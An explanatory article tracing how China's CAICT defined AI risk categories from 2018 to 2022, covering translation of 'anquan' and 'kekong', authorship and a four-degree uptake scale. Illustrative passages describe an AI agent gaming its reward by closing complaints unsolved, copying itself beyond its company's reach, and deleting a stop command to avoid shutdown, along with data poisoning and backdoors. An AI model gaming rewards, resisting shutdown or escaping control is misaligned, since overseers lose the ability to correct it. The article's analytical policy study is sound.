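# How the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) changed its categories of AI risk, 2018 to 2025

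## CAICT, its reports and the words for safety and control

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院) is a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It advises the ministry, helps write technical standards, tests equipment and software, and publishes white papers on new technologies. Its first white paper on the risks of artificial intelligence, the AI Security White Paper of September 2018, sorted the technical risks into network, data, algorithm and information-content security. By the report dated 2025, CAICT was also writing about generative models, agents (AI systems that plan and take actions with tools), and experiments in which models deceived people or resisted shutdown.

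Translators at Stanford and Georgetown have put several of these reports into English, and readers could take the newer ones as a sign that Chinese officials now share the worries of AI safety researchers abroad. How well the reports support that reading depends on when CAICT began to use the language of loss of control and misalignment, and on whether it explained the ideas, cited evidence for them, and attached any test or duty to them.

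### What CAICT can and cannot do

CAICT began as a telecommunications body, and some people in the industry still use its old name, the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a reference work from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes CAICT as low-key but with "outsized influence" on the sector. CAICT certified equipment in China's 5G trials and takes part in the government's security reviews of network products. Its experts contributed to the Cybersecurity Law and sit on working groups of the national committee for information security standards.

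CAICT says in its service guide, *产品服务导册* (2021), that it had led or supported the drafting of 17 national-level documents and 112 ministry documents since 2013. In *Introduction to CTTL Terminal Labs*, CTTL-Terminals, CAICT's laboratory for phones and other terminals, claims to be a national authority on testing. In AI, CAICT leads work on an industry standard for risk management and is building a database of AI vulnerabilities. It also runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), the industry body through which it organises benchmarks and company pledges.

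CAICT's white papers are not regulations. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must follow the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other departments in 2023. CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences described those rules in a November 2023 report, part of which the researcher Jeffrey Ding translated as *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)*. Article 17 of the measures requires services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people to file their algorithms and carry out a security assessment. The Cyberspace Administration issues the filing numbers, and had issued 100 for generative algorithms by the time of the report. CAICT's role was to explain the system and suggest improvements, which companies were not required to follow.

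DigiChina's reading of the white papers gives another reason not to treat the reports as settled state policy. It saw them partly as an attempt by the industry ministry to claim a role in new technologies while several centres of power in Beijing were competing to set standards. A new risk category may therefore partly reflect what the ministry wants to oversee.

### Who wrote which report

CAICT's reports on AI risk come from at least four of its research institutes. The Security Institute wrote CAICT's *人工智能数据安全白皮书* (AI Data Security White Paper, 2019) and holds the copyright in its own name. In that paper, its project team claimed the 2018 white paper as its own earlier work. The bibliography of a Chinese book on AI security, *人工智能安全*, also credits the Security Institute with the 2018 paper, as well as with an AI Security Framework of December 2020.

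After that the authorship scatters. The research arm of the retailer JD.com co-wrote CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), whose title page names no institute within CAICT. At the end of 2023, three reports on large AI models appeared within about two months, each from a different combination of authors:

- The Policy and Economics Institute worked with a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences on CAICT and Chinese Academy of Sciences' *大模型治理蓝皮报告* (2023), the Chinese original of the blue paper that Ding translated.
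- The Cloud Computing and Big Data Institute joined an AI company to write SenseTime and CAICT's *大模型可信赖研究报告* (2023), on trustworthy large models.
- The Policy and Economics Institute teamed up with the Industry and Planning Institute on the use of large models in government offices, the subject of CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023).

The AI Institute then produced CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), the AI Risk Governance Report. The latest in the series, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), has 2025 in its title but came out in January 2026. Its title page names only CAICT as a whole, but the text uses the AI Institute's own test data, so that institute may have been involved.

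| Date | Document | CAICT institute | Co-author | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | AI Security White Paper | Security Institute | none known | Government, on national strategy |
| August 2019 | AI Data Security White Paper | Security Institute | none | Government and regulators |
| December 2020 | AI Security Framework | Security Institute | none known | Probably industry |
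| July 2021 | White Paper on Trustworthy AI | none named | JD Explore Academy | Industry |
| November 2023 | Blue Paper on Large Model Governance | Policy and Economics Institute | Key Laboratory of Intelligent Algorithm Security, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Policymakers, then companies |
| December 2023 | Report on Trustworthy Large Models | Cloud Computing and Big Data Institute | SenseTime | Companies that build or deploy models |
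| December 2024 | AI Risk Governance Report | AI Institute | none | Industry |
| January 2026, dated 2025 | AI Safety Governance Report | none named | none | Industry |

The institutes listed for 2018 and 2020 come from the book's bibliography, and those in the other rows come from the title pages. The last column is a judgement based on the prefaces and recommendations. The judgement for the 2020 framework is little more than a guess. CAICT later listed an AI Security Framework among its work for industry, but dated it 2022.

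The reports' intended readers changed along with their writers. The 2018 team wanted AI security handled "at the national strategic level", in the wording of DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), and its list of risks included military and political security. Such categories are of little use in a guide for companies, because a bank or a chatbot developer can do nothing about the military balance. CAICT may therefore still have been worried about these risks even if later reports cover them less or drop them.

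The break shows in the 2025 report, which lists the 2021 white paper, the AI Security Framework and two 2024 reports as the earlier work behind it but omits the 2018 paper. CAICT also thanked Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, a state bank and two telecoms operators for their help with the report. SenseTime, which sells large models, had a larger role in 2023, when it co-wrote a report on whether such models deserve trust. Companies that help draw up a list of risks may well prefer to include those they already know how to manage.

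A new category can result from a new institute, co-author or audience as easily as from a change in CAICT's views. Comparisons are safest between reports with the same readership, such as those of December 2024 and 2025. The same category adopted by two institutes with different readers is also stronger evidence of a change in views than a category that appears once in one report.

### One word for safety and security

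The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both security, which is protection against people who mean harm, and safety, which also covers harm that nobody intended. In its 2019 white paper, CAICT described an example of each under a single heading on abnormal data. The security problem was a printed pattern designed to hide a person from AI video surveillance. The other example involved no attacker: a Tesla's automated driving system failed to recognise a white truck against a blue sky.

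Translators differ on whether to render *anquan* as "safety" or "security". DigiChina's English translation of the 2018 paper has "security" in its title but "safe and steady development" in the text. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists AIIA's company pledge of December 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). When CAICT presented an expanded version in July 2025, the official English title used "Security and Safety" for the single word *anquan*, as the text reproduced in Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) shows.

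The problem also arises when translating from English into Chinese. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to mark a change of focus. The two names would be the same in Chinese, and CAICT printed them in English when it reported the change.

An English title containing "AI safety" is therefore weak evidence that CAICT had taken up the concerns that term refers to abroad. The examples given under the heading are better evidence. Below, "security" means protection from attack or hostile use, and "safety" means prevention of harm from the system's own behaviour.

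### Three senses of "controllable"

*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", causes more trouble, since CAICT uses it for three quite different things.

One is independence from foreign suppliers. In DigiChina's translation, the 2018 team called for "secure and controllable development" of sensors, smart chips and basic algorithms so that China could escape a "stranglehold" on the foundations of its AI industry. The 2025 report still has a looser version of this idea, in which banks install purchased models on their own premises to keep outside technology controllable, whether or not the supplier is foreign.

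Another is reliable operation, with some way for people to check or override the machine. The 2025 report has an example from coal mining. An AI system that directs work in a mine has to give a confidence level and the main reasons for each decision, and a set of built-in safety rules then checks the result. CAICT called the outcome both intelligent and controllable. (The check in this case is automatic. In other settings a person does the overriding.)

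The sense that matters most for the later reports is human control over AI itself. In the same document, CAICT classed tests in which models obstructed their own shutdown as problems of safety and controllability. A model could obstruct its shutdown even if all its chips were Chinese and its software had no bugs.

"Controllable" is also part of an official formula. CAICT and JD Explore Academy opened their 2021 paper with an October 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping asked for AI to be secure, reliable and controllable. CAICT began its 2024 report with China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which lists the same three qualities plus fairness. CAICT can repeat the formula without meaning any of the three senses in particular, so we would learn very little from counting how often the word appears.

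### Loss of control and misalignment

Loss of control and misalignment are both more specific than any term in the formula. In international debates, *loss of control* (失控) means that an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, and *alignment* (对齐) is the work of preventing it. CAICT has used the Chinese terms without defining them. In one sentence of the 2025 report, it named both the failure of value alignment and technology out of control as systemic problems, without elaborating.

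Suppose a company rewards an AI customer-service agent for every complaint it closes, and the agent learns to close complaints without solving them. This is misalignment, because the agent has learned to do something other than what the company wanted. The company can still switch the agent off and retrain it, so there has been no loss of control. There would be if the agent had copied itself to servers the company couldn't reach and kept running there.

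Misuse differs from uncontrollability because the harmful aim belongs to a person. The 2023 blue paper describes attackers who got ChatGPT to write code for exploiting a target's vulnerabilities, in which case the model does what its user wants. CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also treated the two as separate when they listed "uncontrollability and misuse" among the risks of large models. The categories can still overlap, since a criminal might release an agent on purpose and then find that nobody can stop it.

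In an ordinary malfunction, the system fails without pursuing an aim that conflicts with its makers' aims. The Tesla, for example, failed to detect the truck. Invented facts in a chatbot's answer are usually malfunctions too, though the distinction is less clear if training has rewarded the model for sounding confident.

CAICT uses two terms in ways that make these distinctions easy to miss. CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences called the abilities of large models "uncontrollable" partly because developers cannot predict at what size a new ability will appear. This unpredictability might lead to a loss of control, but it is not itself a loss of control. Much of what the 2025 report covers as "safety alignment" (安全对齐) is extra training on examples of safe and unsafe answers. This training improves how a model replies to dangerous requests, but it may have much less effect on what an agent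 pursues over a long task.

### Four degrees of uptake

An institute can borrow a phrase from abroad without borrowing the thinking behind it. This reference therefore grades how far CAICT took each imported idea, using its own scale of four degrees. CAICT has no equivalent scale. An invented sentence shows how the scale works: "An AI system might keep running after its operator orders it to stop."

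1. **Mentioned.** The sentence turns up in a preface, perhaps as something that "some scientists warn". Readers learn that the worry exists.
2. **Made a risk category.** The sentence gets a heading of its own, such as "loss-of-control risk", next to data leaks and biased decisions. The institute now counts the problem as part of its subject, but has not said how it would come about.
3. **Explained by a mechanism with evidence.** The sentence grows: "An AI system might keep running after its operator orders it to stop, because its training rewarded finished tasks and stopping leaves the task unfinished; in 200 trials it deleted the stop command 14 times." A reader can now dispute the explanation or repeat the trials.
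4. **Tied to a test or duty.** The sentence gets a consequence: "An AI system might keep running after its operator orders it to stop, so developers must run 200 stop-order trials before release and hold back any system that fails one."

A document can skip a degree. For example, a benchmark that tests for deception reaches the fourth degree without the third if nobody at CAICT has explained why a model would deceive. The evidence for the third degree can also come from outside CAICT. If a CAICT report cites an American experiment to support an explanation, the idea has reached the third degree in that report, even though CAICT made no finding of its own.

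The fourth degree would include a benchmark that companies may skip, a pledge they sign voluntarily and a rule from the Cyberspace Administration. CAICT can provide only the first two on its own authority.

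## 2018 to 2020: network, data, algorithm and content security

The Security Institute worked on network and data security before it turned to AI. In July 2018 it published a white paper on big data security, which DigiChina translated, and in September it published the AI Security White Paper. Over the next two years it published a separate report on one of that paper's categories, then wrote a framework to help companies defend their AI systems.

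The 2018 paper traced the risks of AI to the technology's immaturity and its potential for malicious use. The technology was immature because people could not explain its algorithms and because it relied so heavily on data.

### The six categories of 2018

In DigiChina's translation, the team divides AI risks into six categories. The last column below shows whether each risk requires someone to intend harm. That column is an interpretation, since CAICT did not sort its risks this way.

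| Category | What the 2018 team put in it | Does anyone have to mean harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Vulnerabilities and backdoors in network infrastructure and in learning frameworks (the software libraries that developers use to build AI); malicious uses of AI that threaten whole networks | Usually |
| Data | Biased training data, unauthorised tampering, leaks of private data | For tampering, yes; for bias, no |
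| Algorithm | Problems in design and decision-making, "black-box" algorithms whose workings people cannot follow, defective models | No |
| Information | AI in the spread of information; the content of smart products and apps | Usually |
| Society | Structural unemployment, harm to ethics and morality, injury to people | No |
| National security | Threats to the military and the political system from AI in military operations and public opinion | Usually |

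The team used "information security" to mean the control of content. It listed software that helps people censor harmful material and monitor public opinion among the useful applications of AI.

The team regarded network, data, algorithm and information risks as risks in cyberspace, and reasoned that they would pass more directly into society, the economy and national politics as AI became part of the real economy. It therefore added the categories for society and national security. The overview doesn't argue this in more detail, but a case in CAICT's 2019 paper fits the argument. In that case, a content risk becomes a national security risk when hostile forces forge a video of a political leader, the public cannot tell that it is fake, and unrest follows.

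Unemployment need not result from any of the four technical risks. Employers lay people off when machines do the job well, even if nobody has hacked a network or tampered with data. Military AI can also endanger a country while working as its owners intended. The two broader categories therefore include risks that do not result from the four technical ones, and the overview does not explain where those risks come from.

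### Cybersecurity with algorithms added

The 2018 categories look like an extension of internet security to AI. Three of them, network, data and content security, would also suit a social media company that used no AI. The paper added a category for algorithms and put some AI problems, such as vulnerabilities in learning frameworks and bias in training data, under the older headings.

The remedies came from the same trade. The team wanted AI companies to work with cybersecurity companies, which had databases of vulnerabilities and incidents to offer. It proposed platforms for practising attack and defence, libraries of test samples, and a public service to test and certify AI products. Regulators could start with trial supervision of recommendation algorithms, self-driving cars, service robots and smart homes. The team also gave one of the three parts of its scheme to the use of AI as a security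 tool, for instance to detect intruders, prevent data leaks and assess credit risk. (The other two parts were the risks themselves and how to manage them.)

Security specialists ask who might attack a system, how they would get in, and what they would gain. These questions work well for finding a backdoor in a software library, but less well for finding a system that pursues the wrong goal without having been attacked. Such a system could fit in the algorithm category, since a design problem does not require an attacker. But the team's description of the category covers only black boxes and defective models, not systems that act against their makers' wishes.

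### Asimov, Asilomar and human values

The 2018 team knew of older and larger worries about AI. Its introduction mentioned Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics from 1942, fictional rules under which robots must not harm people and must obey them. It also mentioned the 23 Asilomar principles for AI, which came out of a 2017 conference in California and which Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk supported.

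One Asilomar principle, on alignment, is that designers of highly autonomous AI systems should ensure that the systems' goals and behaviour agree with human values. Another is that AI that can rapidly improve or copy itself should be subject to strict safety and control measures. The 2018 team discussed neither idea in its introduction. It cited Asimov and Asilomar to show that people had long wanted AI to be secure and ethical, then went straight on to technical immaturity and misuse.

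The recommendations on ethics, near the end of the paper, resemble the Asilomar list more closely. In one sentence, the team asked for AI to be more consistent with human values, for countries to avoid an AI arms race, and for all of society to share in the prosperity that AI creates. The Asilomar list has a principle on each of these subjects, and its principle on prosperity uses nearly the same words, so the team probably borrowed from the list.

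If so, it left out the most relevant part of the Asilomar principle on values, which is about the goals of highly autonomous systems. The 2018 recommendation is instead about ethical norms for researchers and developers. The team did not explain how an AI system might come to conflict with human values or how anyone could check. On the four-degree scale, the idea was only mentioned. It appears in the advice but not in the six categories of risk.

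DigiChina translated the overview and the recommendations but left out the three chapters between them, so the English text does not show whether the team discussed highly autonomous systems in those chapters. If it did, the discussion had no visible effect on the six categories. In 2019 the team summarised its earlier paper as covering network, data, algorithm and information security, plus challenges to politics, the military and society, and did not mention autonomous systems.

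The recommendations do mention more general AI, as a goal. The team hoped that research with other countries would make AI decisions more robust and secure, and help the field move from specialised to general intelligence. Outside China, worries about loss of control often start with this move to general intelligence.

In 2019 the team cited the Asilomar principles again, but only on privacy. It cited the principles that people should be able to access and control the data they generate, and that AI's use of personal data should not curtail their freedom. This is weak evidence that the team had no interest in the other principles, because its subject that year was data. But it shows that CAICT could cite Asilomar without raising any concern about the control of advanced AI.

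### A controllable industry

In the 2018 paper, "controllable ecology" refers to China's control over its AI industry, including the network of companies and suppliers that make it up, rather than to keeping AI itself under control. The team wanted more research on the industry's bottlenecks and wanted China to be better able to direct the industry's development on its own. They described the industry as an inverted triangle, with many applications resting on a narrow base of basic technology.

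"Secure and controllable" likewise refers to China's hold on basic technology, though the team's roadmap combined Chinese innovation with imported technology.

"Controllable" also appears in a passage on regulation, which says the government should keep the effects of new technology within a "controllable range", in DigiChina's wording, while giving industry space to mature. For example, officials could limit where companies test self-driving cars. None of these passages is about a machine that escapes human control.

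### The 2019 paper divides up data security

In August 2019 the Security Institute took the data category and built a new scheme from it. CAICT's 2019 paper sorts the risks by their relation to AI:

- **Risks that AI systems face.** Someone can poison the training data or feed a running system misleading inputs. Attackers can also reconstruct private data from a model, or exploit holes in open-source frameworks.
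- **Risks that the use of AI causes.** Companies collect too much personal data or misuse it, and biased data leads to unfair decisions. Criminals use AI to steal data and to make deepfakes, which are convincing forgeries of a person's face or voice.
- **Governance problems that AI makes worse.** Data becomes more valuable, so disputes over who owns it grow sharper, and companies have more reason to move it across borders illegally.

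The team supported many of these entries with real incidents. In February 2019, a Chinese facial recognition company leaked the data of more than 2.5 million people. In a 2017 criminal case, hackers in Zhejiang province used AI to read captchas, the distorted characters that websites use to keep out bots. Their program was right more than 95% of the time and solved captchas 25.9 billion times in the three months before police shut it down.

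When CAICT divided the data category, it also broadened it. In 2018 it had listed vulnerabilities in learning frameworks under network security. In 2019 it classed them as a data risk, because attackers could use them to alter or steal data. It also classed deepfakes as a data risk, because AI learns to make them from data, though they could have gone under information security. Almost any AI risk could qualify on that basis, so the category's growth from a few words to 11 entries is a poor measure of how many new dangers CAICT had found.

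The distinction between risks to AI and risks from its use outlasted the individual entries, and CAICT applied a similar one to AI as a whole in 2024. The distinction was useful in practice because it helped separate problems engineers can address, such as a poisoned data set, from those that may need a new law, such as a dispute over cross-border data.

### A framework for defenders

In December 2020 the institute published *人工智能安全框架（2020年）* (AI Security Framework), in which Wei Liang, Wei Wei and colleagues (2020) set out how companies could defend AI systems step by step. They restricted the framework to what they called inherent security (内生安全), meaning problems in AI infrastructure, design and development, and any failures these directly cause. They left misuse, which had filled much of the earlier papers, mainly to laws and regulators.

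The Security Institute had five outside partners: Baidu, Tencent, the cybersecurity company 360, the AI security start-up RealAI and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The industry ministry's cybersecurity bureau guided the work. The framework includes several of the partners' products as examples of good defence, among them RealAI's testing platform and Baidu's security package for self-driving cars. The choice of risks suited companies that already sold products to address them, though it may still be sound.

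Wei and colleagues gave AI systems six goals: lawful use, reliable and controllable functions, trustworthy data, fair decisions, explainable behaviour and traceable incidents. They then borrowed a ladder of five capabilities from the Sliding Scale of Cyber Security, which Robert M. Lee, an analyst at the American training organisation SANS, had published in 2015:

1. **Architecture.** Developers build protection into the system, for example by designing a self-driving car to return control to a person in danger.
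2. **Passive defence.** They put protective software around the system to catch attacks such as altered images.
3. **Active defence.** Specialists watch the running system, analyse incidents and restore normal service.
4. **Threat intelligence.** They collect information about new threats and use it to update the defences.
5. **Counter-attack.** The company traces its attackers and takes legal action against them.

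Wei and colleagues adapted this ladder even though they thought existing cybersecurity frameworks were unsuitable for AI. They admitted that the technology of the time supported only architecture and passive defence, and that the rest needed more research. Using an academic search engine, they counted 28,700 papers on AI security risks published in 2019 and 12,600 on defences. The most studied of the topics they compared was attacks with adversarial examples, which are inputs subtly altered to fool a model. Their eight leading topics also included poisoning, backdoors, privacy, explainability and deepfakes, but none concerned the goals an AI system might pursue.

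CAICT's 2025 report dates the framework to 2022, which is probably an error. The framework's cover is dated December 2020, and the bibliography of the Chinese book on AI security gives 9 December 2020 as the release date. No separate 2022 edition has come to light, though a little-known later edition remains possible. The wrong year may have come from CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)* (2022), a general survey of the field. The Chinese original, *人工智能白皮书（2022 年）* (2022), has a diagram titled "AI security framework", and if the diagram repeats the 2020 scheme, someone may have taken the year from there. It is at least as likely that someone simply wrote 2022 instead of 2020.

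### Poisoned training data in all three papers

An attacker can make an antivirus program ignore a particular virus without changing its code. The program learns from examples that people have labelled safe or dangerous, so the attacker adds some misleading ones. Once trained, the program lets the virus through.

The 2018 overview briefly lists unauthorised tampering under data security. This made poisoning part of a risk category, but the overview does not explain how the tampering would work.

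In 2019 the team described two ways of poisoning data. An attacker can plant bad samples in the training data to shift a model's boundary between safe and dangerous files, as in the antivirus example. An attacker can also send false feedback to a system that learns from its users. The team warned that poisoning could make self-driving cars break traffic rules or cause accidents. In the military, false information could cause an autonomous weapon to start up or attack.

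The weapon is the 2019 paper's closest example of a machine out of control, but an enemy has deceived it, and it has no conflicting aim of its own. The team explained poisoning clearly and in a way that was easy to check, but cited no actual case or experiment, so the explanation fell short of the third degree.

In 2020, Wei and colleagues cited 2017 work at Stanford that had demonstrated data poisoning against deep neural networks. They also reported that Gmail security researchers had found four attempts in 2017 and 2018 to skew Gmail's spam filter by marking large amounts of spam as legitimate mail.

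They then suggested several defences to companies. A company can limit how much training data it accepts from each user, which would weaken an attack like the one on Gmail. It can attach a hidden label to the data that records the supplier, the time of collection and a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the data). It can also train a trial model on the suspect data, look for samples that the model represents unusually, and remove them.

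Each defence has gaps. A hash reveals tampering that happens after the label is made, but it cannot show that the supplier's data was trustworthy to begin with. If it wasn't, the company can use the label only to identify who is responsible. Wei and colleagues noted that a related method for finding backdoors requires a sample of the poisoned data in advance, which defenders seldom have.

Poisoning had now reached the third degree and was close to the fourth. Wei and colleagues said that data security tests would help against it, but the two tests they described check whether a company handles data legally and whether outsiders can extract it. Neither would detect a poisoned sample. Companies received advice on how to defend themselves but had no specific test to pass and no duty to act.

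### A wrong objective and "loss of control"

The same framework contains the clearest early trace of the idea of misalignment in these papers. Wei and colleagues warned that a system's behaviour could become uncontrollable if its designers failed to build what they intended. For example, a designer might give an algorithm the wrong objective function, the formula that defines success, and the algorithm would then damage its surroundings while carrying out its task.

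*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had described the same problem four years earlier. It defined accidents as unintended harmful behaviour that may come from poor design, and traced some of them to a wrong objective function. In one example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Wei and colleagues' version is so similar that they may have known the paper, directly or at second hand. They did not cite it, though their framework has 34 footnotes, most of them to technical papers.

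The 2020 passage goes further than the 2018 remark about human values. It names a cause and a result, and it belongs to the framework's list of design and development risks. It therefore meets the second degree but only part of the third, because Wei and colleagues gave no evidence from an experiment or incident that a wrong objective had done harm.

CAICT's reports from these years also used the word *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", including in a heading about the dangers of AI applications. The section under that heading covers industrial systems that pollute the environment after a malfunction or an attack, and cars, drones and medical robots that injure people. It also covers criminals who forge videos of politicians with software that works as they intend. None of these cases depends on whether people could regain control of the system. Anyone who searched CAICT's reports for the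 word alone would therefore conclude that its later worry about loss of control began several years earlier than it did.

The goal of reliable and controllable functions comes a little closer to the risk of losing control of AI, because it requires a system to always behave as expected and remain under a human operator's control. But the dangers Wei and colleagues named in this passage were altered inputs and backdoors. They wanted the operator to stay in control despite attackers, and did not suggest that the system itself might resist.

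Wei and colleagues offered specific defences against poisoned data but none against a wrong objective. Their tests for algorithms covered robustness, fairness and explainability. Explanations might reveal a badly chosen objective, but they did not mention this. One of their general safeguards hands a decision back to a person when the system's confidence falls below a set level. This would help when a car could not clearly identify an object, but the system's confidence may stay high when its objective is wrong. The one-touch stop buttons they described in Waymo's and Baidu's cars would be more useful, provided a passenger notices the problem and the button works.

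## 2021 and 2022: from security risks to trustworthy systems

In July 2021 CAICT released its white paper on trustworthy AI at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It wrote the paper with JD Explore Academy, a JD.com research lab. CAICT's earlier papers had mostly listed ways AI could do harm, though the 2020 framework also set goals for a secure system. The new paper mainly described what a good system should be like, and was for companies that wanted customers to trust their products.

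### Five risks and five properties

*More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (He, 2021) lists five risks from the paper: insecure algorithms, opaque models, biased decisions, unclear responsibility and loss of privacy. Each risk had a corresponding property that a trustworthy system should have. The names of the properties below follow policy analyst Matt Sheehan's commentary for MacroPolo, *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021).

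| Risk | Property meant to answer it | Ways to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure algorithms | Reliable and controllable | Tests with attacks and disturbed inputs; stronger defences |
| Opaque models | Transparent and explainable | Pictures of a model's inner states; simpler models that imitate it |
| Discrimination | Diversity and inclusiveness | More balanced data; numerical measures of fairness |
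| Unclear responsibility | Delineation of responsibility | New laws; commercial insurance |
| Loss of privacy | Data protection | Federated learning; differential privacy |

The last column also draws on CAICT's 2022 white paper, which summarises the techniques and cites the 2021 paper. Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays with its owners. Differential privacy adds random noise, so a result reveals very little about any one person. Responsibility is the only property without a technique of its own. CAICT and JD Explore Academy wanted more legislation on trustworthy AI and commercial insurance for it, which can help the victims of an accident but can't show in advance that a system is safe.

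Properties are easier for a company to work with than risks. For example, a company can measure how often a known attack fools its face recognition system and whether the next version does better, but it can't prove that no attack will ever succeed.

The list came largely from a self-discipline pledge that the industry alliance, AIIA, had drafted in 2019. CAICT and JD Explore Academy cited the final version. In DigiChina's translation of the draft, five consecutive articles cover secure and controllable systems, transparency, privacy, responsibility, and diversity, in the same order as the white paper's properties. Under a later article, companies would make such principles measurable and develop ways to assess them.

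Sheehan noticed that the properties also almost exactly match a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte. That framework came out in 2020, a year after the alliance's draft, so it can't be the source of the Chinese list. Both lists probably drew on international principles of the time, such as those the OECD adopted in May 2019. CAICT reused the 2021 principles in its 2024 report.

### What "reliable and controllable" asks for

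DigiChina translates the pledge's version of this property as "secure/safe and controllable", giving both meanings of *anquan*. CAICT and JD Explore Academy use "reliable" instead, which avoids the ambiguity, though the tests for the property cover both attacks and accidents.

The draft pledge asks companies to assess a system's risks and to improve its maturity, robustness and resistance to tampering. People must also be able to supervise the system, and it must be ready to be "promptly taken over by humans" to prevent harm from "loss of system control". The pledge uses that phrase alongside immature technology and tampering, so it refers to a system that has broken down or come under attack, though in a recent paper it could refer to AI that escapes its makers.

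The techniques fit this reading because CAICT grouped them under "stability" (稳定性). In 2022 it named poisoning, adversarial examples and backdoors as the attacks that a stable system should withstand. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker trains into a model, so that the model misbehaves only when the trigger appears.

CAICT was especially interested in attacks that use physical objects. Printed glasses can confuse a face recognition system, and stickers on a stop sign can make a self-driving car read it as a speed limit sign. Huawei and Baidu had built tools to test for such weaknesses. CAICT described the tools as based on "fuzzy theory", probably meaning fuzz testing, in which engineers feed a system large numbers of altered inputs and look for failures.

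*Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021), a paper by researchers at JD.com, explained in more detail how engineers measure robustness, which it defined as the ability to deal with execution errors, erroneous inputs or unseen data. These problems can occur without an attacker. For example, a car's vision system may work in sunshine but fail in rain, its laser sensor may pick up beams from other cars, and a very large image may make a recognition program hang.

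For attacks, Li and colleagues gave a core measure, the size of the smallest change to an input that makes the system answer differently. In symbols, this is the size of the smallest *δ* for which *f(x + δ)* differs from *f(x)*, where *f(x)* is the system's answer to an input *x*. Testers rarely know this number exactly, but they can find upper and lower bounds for it. If an attack succeeds with a change of size 3, the number is at most 3. If a mathematical proof also shows that no change smaller than 1 can succeed, the number lies between 1 and 3. A better defence should raise both bounds.

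None of these tests would reveal whether a system has the right goal, although Sheehan wrote that most work on trustworthy AI tries to ensure that systems do what people intend, which sounds close to alignment. A system can be robust and still pursue the wrong objective, the problem that Wei and colleagues had raised in CAICT's 2020 framework. The cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might pass every test above and still break vases, in any lighting and even when attackers tried to change its behavior.

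In each of these tests, something outside the system disturbs it, or the system meets a situation it can't handle. None involves a system that resists control. The property could still have expanded to cover resistance, since a delivery robot that sometimes drives away when a tester presses its stop button fails the takeover requirement, whatever the reason. But a tester who expects only faults will probably check for a jammed button or a weak radio signal. To find resistance, the tester would also have to press the button when stopping would keep the robot from finishing its delivery, and compare the results.

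### General AI as a reason for caution

CAICT and JD Explore Academy recommended a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work that people do. In 2018, CAICT had presented general intelligence only as a goal.

The advice may have come from the academy, though this is only a guess. JD (2021) listed quantum computing and ethics among the academy's six fields and said the academy aimed at disruptive technologies, so its staff had reason to think further ahead than a product tester would. AGI was not one of the five risks, and none of the five properties was specific to it, so the danger of advanced AI counts only as mentioned on the four-degree scale.

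*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), published in a Chinese engineering journal, traced the danger to three sources: models that people can't explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people can't control. It proposed assessing an AGI's motives as well as its abilities and behaviour, and giving it human values. The claim about consciousness is speculative, and a system could resist control without being conscious. But the article shows that CAICT could have found the idea of a machine with its own motives in Chinese in the year it published the white paper.

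A broader version of the worry also appeared close to CAICT, in the first article of the alliance's draft pledge, which calls on the industry to prevent AI from "weakening and replacing humanity's position". That article is not one of the five that became the white paper's properties, and it would be much harder to turn into a test.

### The 2022 white paper

CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022) surveys the whole field, from chips to legislation. It lists "trustworthiness and safety" as one of three directions for AI's development, alongside technical innovation and engineering practice. CAICT described trustworthy AI as a bridge between governance and industry. According to CAICT, the term had once referred mainly to the state of a product, but now also covered how a company manages, develops and runs its systems.

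CAICT also reprinted the AI Security Framework as a diagram, with a footnote linking to the December 2020 release page. This makes it more likely that the framework's wrong date came from the 2022 paper. The text around the diagram covers goals, capabilities, technology and management, but omits the 2020 warning about a wrong objective.

The list of risks grew again. CAICT sorted them into three groups:

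- **Technical risks** come from fragile models, black boxes and biased data.
- **Legal risks** include disputes over privacy, liability, and whether a machine can be an inventor. An Australian court had ruled in July 2021 that it could, contrary to the position in Britain and the United States.
- **Risks to ethics and social order** include discrimination, changes in employment and physical harm. In August 2021 the payments company Xsolla dismissed 147 people, a third of its staff, after an algorithm judged them unengaged and unproductive.

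"Loss of control" (失控) appears once, in the nickname of a scandal over Tesla cars. CAICT used the case to show how hard it can be to assign responsibility when people doubt a driver-assistance system. The phrase still had this meaning in *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, a presentation by CAICT's Wang (2023). Wang cited a news organisation's count that attributed more than 90% of Tesla accidents to "loss of control", and listed this under the safety of self-driving cars.

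By April 2022, large language models were already a main subject for CAICT. It mentioned OpenAI's GPT-3 and half a dozen Chinese and foreign successors. It described models that handle text, images and speech together as a useful step towards more general AI, without any warning about this. The technical risks in the paper would apply equally to an image classifier from 2018. CAICT cited the Asilomar principles again, this time as the start of a worldwide wave of ethical guidelines, and again left out those on the goals and control of advanced systems.

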